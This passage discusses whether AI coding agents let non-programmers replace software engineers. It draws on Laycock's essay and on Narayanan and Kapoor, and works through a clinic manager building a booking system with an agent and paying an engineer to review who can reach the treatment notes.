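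Laycock (2026), the chief technology officer of Thoughtworks, gives engineers a larger role. *Citizens Build, Agents Execute, Experts Govern* describes executives who build an application over a weekend and then ask why their engineers aren't ten times as fast. Laycock's answer is that new questions arise once a business depends on the software: what happens if a service it relies on fails, whether someone else could understand it in two years, and whether it would pass an audit. In Laycock's experience, people don't ask these questions while building unless an experienced engineer is in the room. Thoughtworks has an interest in that answer, but the questions are real, and they concern both the foundations of a new system and its later life.

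Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that clients won't replace engineers. People hoped that FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL would each let non-programmers write their own software, but were disappointed each time because the hard part was making good decisions and taking responsibility for them. The precedent is imperfect because those languages did exactly what the user wrote, whereas an agent can ask the clinic's manager who should be allowed to see treatment notes, even if she hadn't considered the question.

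Suppose she does build the booking system herself, with an agent, over a few weekends. She may get the rooms right sooner than a hired developer would, because she walks past them every day. She can tell the agent that the receptionist mustn't open treatment notes, then log in as the receptionist to check, but she can't tell whether a stranger could reach the notes another way. She might pay an engineer to review that for two days, whereas she would once have paid for three months of building. If AI reviewers became good enough, she might not need the engineer either, but she would still have to decide who may read the notes.
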